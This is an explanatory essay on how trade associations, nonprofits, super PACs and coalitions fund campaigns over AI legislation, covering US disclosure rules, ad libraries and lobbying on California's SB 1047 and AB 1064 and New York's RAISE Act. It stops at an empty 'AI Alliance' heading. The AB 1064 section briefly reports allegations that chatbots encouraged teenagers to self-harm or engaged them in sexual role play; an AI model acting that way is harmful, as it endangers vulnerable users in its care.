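# Third-party advocacy groups and paid campaigns in fights over AI law

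## The groups, the money and the disclosure rules

Third-party advocacy groups are organisations that campaign on a bill or a candidate in their own name, with money from companies or donors who have a stake in the result. From 2024 to 2026, legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels worked on rules for AI developers, while trade associations, nonprofits, coalitions and political committees lobbied, bought ads and organised public pressure. AI developers and their investors fund many of these groups, and donors who want stricter regulation fund others. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center campaigns for tighter limits on such spending.

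A company has several reasons to campaign through someone else. The most obvious is cost. If twenty firms dislike the same clause in a bill, a shared campaign costs each of them a twentieth of what it would cost alone, and a shared office can keep lobbyists in state capitals where no single member would hire its own. Firms that compete for customers can also sincerely agree about a law, and a membership body gives them somewhere to settle a common position. Finally, a legislator may discount what a developer says about its own liability, and the developer may hope that the same argument will be more persuasive coming from a federation of small businesses or a parents' group.

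Companies may also want distance from a position that voters dislike. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, so a firm that needs data centres has an obvious motive to let another name appear on the ad. Donors on any side can want this distance. The law firm Venable (2018) observed that many people who give to a sensitive or controversial cause do not want the public to know it. Full disclosure removes that distance, and a friendlier messenger loses much of its value once the audience learns who is paying. Companies can still share costs and pursue common interests under full disclosure.

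### Four kinds of organisation

Companies in an industry join and fund a trade association, which lobbies and advertises in its own name. Most American trade associations fall under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. Many publish a list of members but seldom disclose what each member pays.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit that is tax-exempt under that section of the tax code. It may lobby without limit and generally need not name its donors publicly. It may also spend money on elections, as long as that does not become its main activity. Critics call political spending "dark money" when the public cannot see the original donors.

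Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They date from 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* let corporations and unions spend their own funds on election ads, and an appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org* that the government could not limit contributions to committees that only fund such ads. Super PACs cannot give money to candidates and must name their donors.

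An ad hoc coalition may have no legal existence and consist of just a name, a website and a list of supporters. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), even an informal coalition without a formal name can be a lobbyist's client. But someone has to hold the coalition's money, perhaps a member company, a public relations firm or a nonprofit, and anyone who wants to trace it must first find out who that is.

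Funders often combine these vehicles. Citation Needed's online tracker page *Leading the Future* describes a network of AI-industry super PACs and lists large gifts to them by donor, date and amount, including $12.5 million from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on 11 February 2026. It also covers an affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns against stricter AI regulation, and lists the amount that group has raised as "Undisclosed".

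### How independent a group is

An advocacy group can be more or less independent, depending mainly on who founded it, who funds it, who directs its work, and who knows about the arrangement. A decades-old association with hundreds of members, in which no firm supplies more than a small share of the budget, is highly independent. A coalition that one company's consultants set up a month before a vote has very little independence. If its backers present it as a spontaneous public movement, they are astroturfing.

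Money alone is weak evidence that a donor controls a group. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so a gift may follow a group's position instead of producing it. It helps to know whether the group held its view before the money came, whether it would close if one donor left, and whether the donor's staff approve the ads. The same questions apply to a nonprofit that a philanthropist funds to support AI regulation. Disclosure can also differ between the public, legislators and the group's own endorsers. A group might tell legislators who is paying but not its endorsers, or tell its endorsers but not legislators.

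Federal lobbying rules contain a version of the direction test. An association must name a member as an affiliate only if the member pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a member that pays $30,000 a month ($360,000 a year) towards an association's lobbying, attends the annual meeting and hands over its list of legislative priorities. The association does not have to name that member, because this involvement does not count as taking an active part.

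### Election messages and issue ads

Much of American disclosure law depends on whether an ad tells people how to vote. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, sets out the test in *Making independent expenditures*. An independent expenditure is spending, not coordinated with a campaign, on a message that expressly advocates the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate. Regardless of the sponsor's intent, a message can meet the express advocacy standard through explicit words such as "Smith for Congress", or because a reasonable person could read it as a whole only as a call to elect or defeat someone.

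An issue ad discusses a policy or bill without urging people to vote for or against a candidate. "Representative Smith's AI bill will cost this district jobs. Phone her and tell her to drop it" would ordinarily be an issue ad, even if it hurts Smith's chances in November. In 2002 Congress created an intermediate category, the electioneering communication, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Express Advocacy* defines as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a federal candidate, is aimed at the relevant voters, and runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. Sponsors must report these ads too once their spending passes $10,000. The definition covers television and radio, so it excludes an ad with the same words on a social network in October.

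A 501(c)(4) that buys election messages must report them to the FEC, but how many of its donors it must name is contested. An FEC regulation used to require groups to name only donors who had given for the particular ad being reported, and groups regularly reported spending but no donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure*. A federal court struck the regulation down in 2018, and the Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019) concluded that groups now had to disclose more of their donors than before. According to the Service, a nonprofit can still get around the duty by giving its money to a super PAC to spend, taking funds from limited liability companies (which have no donors in the usual sense), or switching from express calls for a vote to electioneering communications.

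### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Direct lobbying means contacting legislators or officials to influence a bill or rule. Grassroots lobbying means paying to persuade the public to press legislators or officials about a bill. The law firm Wiley lists the usual tools in *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025): letter-writing drives, mass texts, rallies, digital ads, paid influencers, placed opinion articles, and "patch-through" calls, in which a hired caller phones a voter and connects her to her legislator's office.

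Tax regulations draw the line most exactly. The definitions in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, apply to charities that choose to have the tax authorities measure their lobbying by what they spend. They do not govern 501(c)(4)s, but they give a good idea of how narrow the concept can be. A message is grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it, and encourages the audience to act. A sponsor can encourage action in four ways:

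- telling people to contact a legislator or official;
- printing a legislator's address or phone number;
- supplying a petition or a postcard to send;
- identifying a legislator who will vote on the bill as an opponent, as undecided, as the reader's own representative, or as a member of the committee that will consider it.

By that standard, an article that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage is not grassroots lobbying if it includes no call to action, such as a legislator's phone number. But the regulations presume that some paid mass-media ads about highly publicised bills are grassroots lobbying, so a large campaign cannot always avoid that classification by leaving out the call to action.

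The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act excludes grassroots lobbying from its definition of a "lobbying contact", according to the Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). Many states, including California and New York, regulate it. A private meeting with a Senate aide can therefore trigger a public federal report, while a campaign to get ten thousand people to phone the same aide may not.

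### What a nonprofit's tax return shows

Tax-exempt groups file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For a 501(c)(4), it is often the only official financial document open to the public. The form lists total revenue and spending, the names of directors and senior staff, and the five best-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. A separate schedule covers political and lobbying activity.

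Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a group generally lists on Schedule B every contributor who gave $5,000 or more in the year. A 501(c)(4) or trade association enters the amount but writes "N/A" instead of the contributor's name and address. It must keep the names in its own records and show them to the IRS on request. Anyone may inspect the amounts, so a reader can learn that one unnamed donor supplied, say, nine tenths of a group's income, which gives some indication of its independence. For private foundations and political organisations, the public can also see contributors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

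The present rule dates from May 2020. Nonprofits used to report large donors to the IRS by name, but the public did not see the names because the agency blacked them out before releasing the returns, according to Issue One, a group that wants stronger transparency rules. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) reports that the new regulations ended annual reporting of donors' names for groups other than charities and political organisations. According to Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback*, the Treasury and the IRS reasoned that the IRS did not need the names to administer the tax laws, and that collecting them carried risks and burdens. Issue One objected that enforcement agencies had lost a tool for detecting foreign money in elections.

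Donors probably value the older kind of secrecy, which keeps their names from the public. The law-journal article *Dark Money Darker* quotes a conversation in which a man named Clark told the Ohio politician Larry Householder that people could give to a 501(c)(4) and "nobody would ever know". The article suggests that Clark likely had the 2020 change in mind. He may have, but the remark would have been just as true of newspapers and voters ten years earlier.

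The return also comes late. A group whose accounts follow the calendar year must file by mid-May of the next year and can get an automatic extension to mid-November. Money that a nonprofit spends in January may not appear in a public return for 22 months, by which time the legislature has usually finished with the bill.

### What ad libraries show

An ad library is a platform's public archive of political or issue ads. It makes information available much sooner than a tax return does, and for many online campaigns about a bill it is the best record available. Its quality depends on which ads the platform counts as political.

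Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires a "Paid for by" line on ads about elections and on ads about any social issue in the place where they run, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. (Meta no longer accepts most such ads in the European Union.) Meta's *Ad Library tools* says the archive holds these ads for seven years, with their spending, reach and "funding entities". When the company extended the system in 2019, *Offering Greater Transparency for Social Issue, Electoral or Political Ads* explained that staff confirm the advertiser's identity and let the advertiser disclose who is responsible for the ad. Meta now describes the line as verified, but it identifies only the organisation that runs the ad. If a coalition or a 501(c)(4) runs it, the reader sees that group's name but not its donors.

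Meta reports spending on each ad as a range, such as $1,000 to $5,000 (Meta, 2021). A sponsor that ran 200 ads in that range could have spent anywhere from $200,000 to $1 million. Meta has also published totals by advertiser, which reduce this uncertainty.

Google's *Political content* policy defines a US election ad as one that features a federal, state or territorial officeholder or candidate, a political party, or a measure that has qualified for a state or territory ballot. The definition does not include bills before a legislature, so an ad saying "Tell Senator Smith to vote no" qualifies because it features Smith, but one saying only "Stop the AI Licensing Act" does not. Google publishes no spending figures for ads outside the definition, and for those within it, it again gives spending in ranges, as PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to Transparency Center* reports of the company's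 Brazilian archive.

The British group Who Targets Me compared three months of UK data in *Google's "election ads" Policy and Ad Library are a failure of transparency* and found about £7.5 million of advertising in Meta's library against £14,350 in Google's. Part of that gap may reflect where campaigners prefer to buy rather than the definitions, and the figures don't show how much. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that several libraries, including Google's, offer no keyword search, so a researcher who wants every ad about a bill must already know the sponsors' names. Ad libraries also don't cover texts, patch-through calls or placed opinion articles.

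### One million dollars by four routes

Suppose an AI company wants to stop a bill in Congress and has $1 million to spend in February 2026. It has no federal contracts, which would bar it from giving to super PACs. Any ads will run on Facebook and Instagram. The table shows what the public could learn from official filings and the ad library, assuming nobody leaks or volunteers more.

| Route | Donor | Amount | Supplier | Message | Date |
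|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own lobbyists | The company, by name | Its lobbying total for the quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | Staff lobbyists by name; any outside lobbying firm, through that firm's own report | Bill number and specific issue | By 20 April 2026 |
| A trade association's ad: "Call your senators" | The association; the company only as an affiliate, if it helps direct the association's lobbying | A range for each ad | Large contractors only, in the tax return | The ad itself | The ad when it runs; the tax return between May and November 2027 |
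| A 501(c)(4)'s issue ad | The nonprofit | A range for each ad; later, an anonymous $1 million gift | Large contractors only, in the tax return | The ad itself | The ad when it runs; the tax return between May and November 2027 |
| A super PAC's ad against the bill's sponsor | The company, by name | Exact figures for the gift and the spending | Each payee that receives more than $200 | The ad itself, and the candidate it opposes | Spending within 48 hours, or 24 close to an election; the gift in the next regular report |

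The lobbyists' row makes disclosure look more complete than it is. The quarterly report gives a single total for all the company's federal lobbying, so if the company lobbied on nine bills, the report doesn't show how much it spent on any one of them. The form also has no field for what the lobbyists told anyone.

A trade association's lobbying report can leave out the price of its ads. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a company that hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place ads urging citizens to contact their representatives. The plan counts as a lobbying expense, but the media fees do not. An association can instead choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying. It must then include grassroots spending, as *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* explains, but only as part of its overall total.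 Two associations could therefore run identical campaigns and report very different amounts. The tax return may be less helpful for a trade association than for a 501(c)(4), because Schedule B leaves out fees for services and an association might not record a member's payment as a contribution.

The 501(c)(4) gives the company the most anonymity. The company's name never appears in a public record, and the only figure that would reveal the size of its gift becomes public after the congressional session has ended.

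The super PAC has to disclose far more, and sooner, but its filings can still mislead. Its ad can attack the bill's sponsor over taxes or immigration without mentioning AI, and the FEC report will record only that the committee opposed her. The committee may pay a pass-through company that then pays the real suppliers, whose names may not appear. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of a super PAC's funds is not necessarily disclosed. If the company gives its $1 million to a 501(c)(4), and the 501(c)(4) passes the money to the super PAC as its own gift, the public report may name only the nonprofit.

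## California: trade associations against SB 1047 and AB 1064

In the summer of 2024, California's Legislature was considering two bills to make large technology platforms pay for journalism. AB 886, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required companies such as Google to pay news outlets a fee or negotiate with them over the use of their work. Senator Steve Glazer's bill would have charged the biggest platforms a fee that he expected to raise $500 million a year. From July to September, Google reported spending $10.7 million to influence state government, about 41 times its average for the two previous quarters, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. Google paid $7 million of that to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association.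 Both groups ran television and social media ads against the two bills.

Neither bill became law. In August Wicks announced a deal, which she called the best available outcome, in which Google would put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms and the state would add $70 million. Glazer called it an "escape clause" and thought Google had spent heavily on lobbying because a settlement was so much cheaper than his bill. His $500 million estimate covered all the large platforms, but paying even a modest share of that every year would have cost Google far more than a summer of advertising.

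The dispute was about news, but Google's filing shows what California's lobbying reports can reveal when a company campaigns through associations.

### How the lobbying reports work

In California, an organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm must file a quarterly report on Form 635. One that does neither but spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions files Form 645. *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, a rule of the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, covers grassroots lobbying, which a federal report can leave out.

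The law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* explains that filers once reported only a total for such payments, without naming the recipients. Since 2016 they have had to attach a Form 640 that names anyone they paid $2,500 or more in the quarter. According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying* (2016), each entry gives the payee's address, the amount, a running total and a one-letter code for the main purpose, such as A for advertising, P for public affairs (including grassroots campaigns) or R for research and polling.

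Google's payments to the two associations therefore appeared in the filings by name and amount. The associations filed their own reports, and LAist found that almost all of their spending that quarter went to advertising firms based in Washington, D.C. Their lobbying budgets were hundreds of times larger than in the spring. Anyone comparing the filings could trace the money from Google to an association and then to the firms that made or placed the ads. Most of the routes described in the previous section leave a less complete record.

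But the rule has a large exception. A company does not have to report dues "or similar payments" to a genuine association, even if the association spends some of the money on lobbying. Google presumably listed its $9.75 million because the money was for a campaign, not membership. If an association pays for a campaign out of ordinary dues, its report will show the spending but not which members supplied the money.

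A formal lobbying coalition has to disclose more than a trade association does. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Form 635 Report of Lobbyist Employer and Report of Lobbying Coalition* applies the term to groups of ten or more. The commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019) says that a coalition must name every member each quarter and state how much each one paid, and that members filing their own lobbying reports must list the payment too. Companies can share the cost of a campaign in much the same way through either kind of group, but only a coalition has to show the public how much each company paid.

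The reports also come late. Filers have until the end of the month after each quarter, so a payment made on 1 July need not appear until 31 October. The Legislature finished its 2024 session in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed or vetoed the last bills in September, before the public could see Google's payments.

Even a prompt report would not connect a payment to a bill, because the form lists bills and payments separately. In one of the regulator's examples, an organisation pays a firm $100,000 for commercials urging people to contact their legislators in support of a crime bill. The organisation enters the whole amount under code A without mentioning crime. A filer lists a bill only if it, or a lobbying firm acting for it, contacted officials directly about the bill or had instructions to do so. Read literally, the rule lets a group buy ads about a bill without listing it, as long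 as nobody lobbies officials about it on the group's behalf.

Google's report named more than 30 bills, including SB 1047, on the safety of advanced AI models, and did not divide the $9.75 million among them. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* later described about $10 million of Google's 2024 spending as an effort to defeat both AI regulation and a journalism bill. The ads LAist described opposed the journalism bills, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also thought Google's lobbying had been more about journalism. This suggests that journalism was the main target, but Google's filing alone cannot confirm it.

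California has already passed a law, SB 459, that would require faster and more detailed disclosure of lobbying. LegiScan's *CA SB459* lists it as law since 30 September 2022. It creates a category of "issue lobbying advertisement". According to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*, anyone who spends $5,000 or more on such ads in a quarter would have to report within 72 hours each ad's cost, the bill it concerned and the position it took. The ad would have to name whoever paid for it. Clients that hire a new lobbying firm for $5,000 or more in the last 60 days of a session would have to report it within 48 hours. Common Cause, whose California branch sponsored the bill, argued that lobbying reports currently arrive only after legislators have voted.

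None of these rules is in force. They take effect a year after the Secretary of State certifies a new online filing system. The project began in 2016 and is projected to cost $92 million. *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* (Lathan, 2026) reports that the system missed its latest launch date, 16 November 2026, and that the new target is 16 February 2027. If the office certifies the system that day, the ad rules will start in February 2028, more than five years after the bill became law.

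SB 459 would have linked the 2024 ads to the journalism bills within days, but the named sponsors would still have been CCIA and the taxpayers' group. Google's role would have emerged only with the quarterly reports, and the dues exception would have remained. The regulator's lawyers have proposed other changes to the reporting rule to suit the new system. *Prenotice Discussion of Proposed Amendments to Regulations* (Bainbridge and Boyd, 2026) would broaden the reporting of campaign contributions but would not change the rules for dues and advertising. The reports are also difficult to check. The Franchise Tax Board, which audits them, said in its analysis of SB 459 that it did not have enough staff for the lobbying audits it already had.

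### SB 1047 and its 150 opponents

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them before and after release and be able to shut them down completely. Wiener wanted to prevent disasters such as an AI system causing mass casualties or crippling critical infrastructure. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 29 August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

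Google, OpenAI and Meta, which the bill would have regulated, opposed it in their own names while saying that they supported reasonable regulation, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Investors were at least as active. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast in June that the bill would set a precedent for other states and damage innovation well beyond California. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders opposing it.

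The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill was "based on science fiction fantasies". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports that the group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to work at Google and that its funders include Google, Apple and Amazon. Google also opposed the bill directly.

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a tally in a Senate analysis. They included AI companies, business groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

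A tally like this measures how many names a campaign can collect. A company and an association that it funds count as two opponents, and a start-up with five employees counts as much as Google. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, said venture capitalists had been able to mobilise a network of AI companies, and that polls showed broad public support for AI safety rules. He had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, since a venture capital firm can easily reach the companies it has invested in. Many of those companies may have disliked the bill anyway, and the tally doesn't distinguish them from companies that signed as a favour to an investor. It also includes members of Congress and a mayor, who are a different sort of opponent.

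Sign-on letters and campaign websites are also cheap enough that they barely appear in lobbying reports. A filer that pays a designer less than $2,500 for a website can report the cost in a lump sum with other small payments. It need not report the pay of ordinary employees who spend less than a tenth of their working time in a month on the campaign. Wiener said that Google's work against SB 1047 in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that more of it took place online and on social media. His account deserves some weight because a bill's author usually has little reason to play down the opposition. It suggests that lobbying totals are a poor measure of the opposition to SB 1047.

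The objections to SB 1047 deserve consideration regardless of who paid to spread them. Opponents thought the bill would impose immediate costs to prevent speculative harms. They also objected that its cost threshold would exempt a cheap model built for a dangerous purpose but cover an expensive one with harmless uses. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download cannot control how others use them, and opponents worried that these developers might stop publishing if they could be held responsible. Supporters answered that only the largest developers could afford to train the covered models, and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before requiring tests.

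AI developers were divided on SB 1047. After Wiener amended the bill in response to the industry, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement.

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom had asked a group of academic experts for advice after the veto, and their report recommended greater transparency from AI developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some trade associations still objected. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

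### AB 1064 and companion chatbots

Two weeks later he vetoed AB 1064. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill after news reports and lawsuits alleged that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or engaged them in sexual role play. It would have barred companies from offering AI companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges.

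The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1064, as did the technology trade associations TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. The American Innovators Network, a new coalition of AI start-ups and entrepreneurs led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also opposed it. Lima-Strong searched Meta's ad library and found that the network had spent more than $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. More than two dozen said AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms" and block tools that students and teachers needed. Dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on roughly a dozen ads against AB 1064, including one that said teachers would not be equipped to prepare students for the future.

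Together, these sums come to less than one per cent of what Google gave the two associations in the summer of 2024, and the network spent much of its share on other subjects. The two groups may have spent more outside Meta's platforms, but the visible online campaign was probably too small to reach many Californians more than once. The groups may have been aiming at a much smaller audience around the Capitol. Kovacevich's opinion article against the bill appeared in a San Diego news outlet and then circulated among legislators in Sacramento.

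The associations reported more spending on lobbying than Lima-Strong found on ads. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Among the bill's supporters, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported just over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. Tech Oversight's parent organisation receives money from philanthropies including the Omidyar Network, which also funds Tech Policy Press, which published Lima-Strong's article. The four industry groups outspent those two supporters by about five to one, but all six also lobbied on other bills, and no filing shows how much any of them spent on AB 1064.

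The figures also stop on 30 June, before the busiest part of the session, and the next reports were not due until 31 October, after the veto. Bauer-Kahan said that no opponent had ever hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her before. SB 459's 48-hour rule is meant to expose that kind of hiring, but it was not in force.

The classroom ads drew on a legal argument about the bill's scope. Kovacevich thought the bill defined a companion so broadly that few AI tools would fall outside it, and that developers of educational products would hold back. Aodhan Downey of CCIA objected to restricting chatbots that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy. He considered the standard subjective and expected it to lead to many lawsuits.

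AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" standard was demanding. A company can make a chatbot much less likely to produce a harmful answer, but it is very hard to show that no child could ever get one. A cautious company might stop serving minors, including those who used the product for homework. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill required products for children to be "safe by design" and not to do the most harmful things. In her view, a company that cannot rule out a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm should not offer it to children. The two sides disagreed about how much the definition covered and who should bear the risk while safety methods remained imperfect. An ad saying the bill would hurt classrooms did not give voters the information to judge either question.

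Several industry groups preferred Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 to AB 1064. SB 243 required companion chatbots to disclose that they were AI when users might be misled and to have procedures for users who talked about suicide, and it included some protections for minors. The industry opposed this bill too at first, but some groups came to accept it after legislators weakened it. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support shortly before the final vote, complaining, among other things, that legislators had removed independent audits. The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills, and TechNet still had concerns about SB 243.

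The Legislature passed both Padilla's SB 243 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. The two legislators supported each other's bills and said both could operate together. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Common Sense Media then sought a ballot measure on children's use of AI.

### What the companies spent

The table compares CalMatters' totals for the companies' lobbying in California in 2025, the latest full year, with figures for 2024. Google's 2024 figure covers only January to September and comes from LAist's quarterly figures.

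| Company | Lobbying in 2024 | Lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Well below its 2025 total | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | About $11.2 million | More than $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |

OpenAI's total for all of 2025 was less than TechNet reported for six months. That doesn't make OpenAI a minor participant, because the figures exclude ordinary association dues and the value of access that a well-known company can get without paying anyone.

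Lobbying was a fairly small part of Meta's political spending. CalMatters put the company's total in California at nearly $30 million in 2025, including $20 million for its own election committee. Meta also made 34 payments, worth $1,245,000, to nonprofits at the request of state officials, including Newsom. California calls these behested payments and requires their disclosure. A spokesman for Newsom said they do not influence the governor or any state decision. Google made one such payment, of $10,000, at the request of Wiener, whose SB 1047 it had opposed the year before. The disclosure does not show whether a payment like that was meant to improve relations with an opponent or was routine.

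Full-year lobbying totals for 2026 will not be available until at least 31 January 2027, when fourth-quarter reports are due. Spending has already spread to other subjects. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) names Amazon and Anthropic among the companies lobbying in August as legislators considered seven bills on data centres. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric spent the most. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups active in the state's legislative races.

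### Why the governor vetoed the bills

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. He supported the aim of AB 1064 but vetoed it because he thought its restrictions were broad enough to amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. Opponents of both bills had made similar arguments.

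That similarity is weak evidence that the campaigns persuaded Newsom. He could have heard the arguments from a lobbyist, his own staff or the academics who shared some of them, or reached them by reading the bills. Lobbying reports don't record what anyone told the governor's office or how he responded. Kovacevich predicted the SB 1047 veto, arguing that Newsom regarded the technology industry as a crown jewel of the state's economy. If Kovacevich was right, Newsom might have vetoed the bill without any campaign, but the campaign could also have convinced him that the bill threatened the industry.

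Vetoes are also fairly common in California. Newsom rejected nearly 16% of the roughly 1,200 bills that reached him in 2024, and about 18% of those passed in the final days of the session, according to CalMatters. AI bills attract money because they are contentious, and a governor is probably more likely to veto a contentious bill whether or not anyone buys ads about it.

Industry influence is easier to see in the amendments. In 2024 Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fines of up to $1 million for social media companies that harmed children. Meta and several trade groups lobbied on the bill, and a Senate committee then lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger. Pluribus News found that the changes closely followed Meta's recommendations, and Lowenthal shelved the bill because he thought they had altered its purpose. SB 243's history is similar in some respects, but the governor's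 office was also involved. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that legislators had made the late amendments in consultation with Newsom's staff, and Padilla confirmed that he had worked closely with them. Industry groups praised him for tightening the language. It is unclear which changes came from the companies and which from the governor.

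## New York: the campaign to weaken the RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced AI models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Before releasing such a model, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

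The bill also banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) counted as an incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

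In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the Legislature passes it. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and can meanwhile send its sponsors a marked-up version, or "redline". If they accept the changes, she signs the original bill and the Legislature passes a "chapter amendment" the following year; otherwise, she can veto it. The public does not see the details of these negotiations, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After the 213-member Legislature passed the RAISE Act, its opponents therefore had another six months to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it or seek changes.

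### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network (AIN), a coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, began its New York campaign in June 2025, while legislators were still considering the RAISE Act. The coalition also fought California's AB 1064. It planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork in New York, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Its memo to New York legislators opposed the RAISE Act and two other AI bills.

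By October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* had reported, based on state lobbying filings, that AIN had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. Under one contract, for "hyperlocal activation services", J Strategies was to find people who would "champion responsible AI" and to run a "grassroots mobilization" with petitions, social media posts and local outreach.

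Transformer took the advertising figures from ad records. AIN had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act. Those ads had appeared more than 6 million times since late June. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads that appeared about 2 million times between the start of June and early August. Some of the Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office. AIN also advertised on X, which doesn't publish spending data.

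If the Google figure came from the company's own archive, the ads probably named Hochul or another officeholder, because Google doesn't publish spending for ads that mention only a bill. AIN did name Hochul on its website, where it asked people to tell her to veto the RAISE Act.

David Dayen of *The American Prospect* wrote in December that AIN was also texting New Yorkers to urge them to oppose the bill. News reporting is the only source for the texts, and Dayen did not say how many were sent or how much they cost.

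The contracts and the ads add up to more than $350,000, but Transformer reported only that AIN had put "at least $300,000" into fighting AI regulation in the state. The lower figure may be safer, because the amount paid under a contract can differ from its stated value, and a lobbying firm's fee can include some of the advertising cost.

The San Francisco Public Press calls the drive to "champion responsible AI" astroturfing and attributes it to the super PAC Leading the Future, although Transformer found the phrase in AIN's contract. Whether it was astroturfing depends on what officials knew. AIN's page *Stop the RAISE Act* named the group in a "Paid for by" line, and City & State had identified Andreessen Horowitz as a backer from the start, so a reader who looked could find out who was behind the campaign. But the governor's staff might have thought a form letter or a recruited volunteer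 was independent, and Transformer's account does not show whether the recruits told officials who had recruited them.

### The AI Alliance

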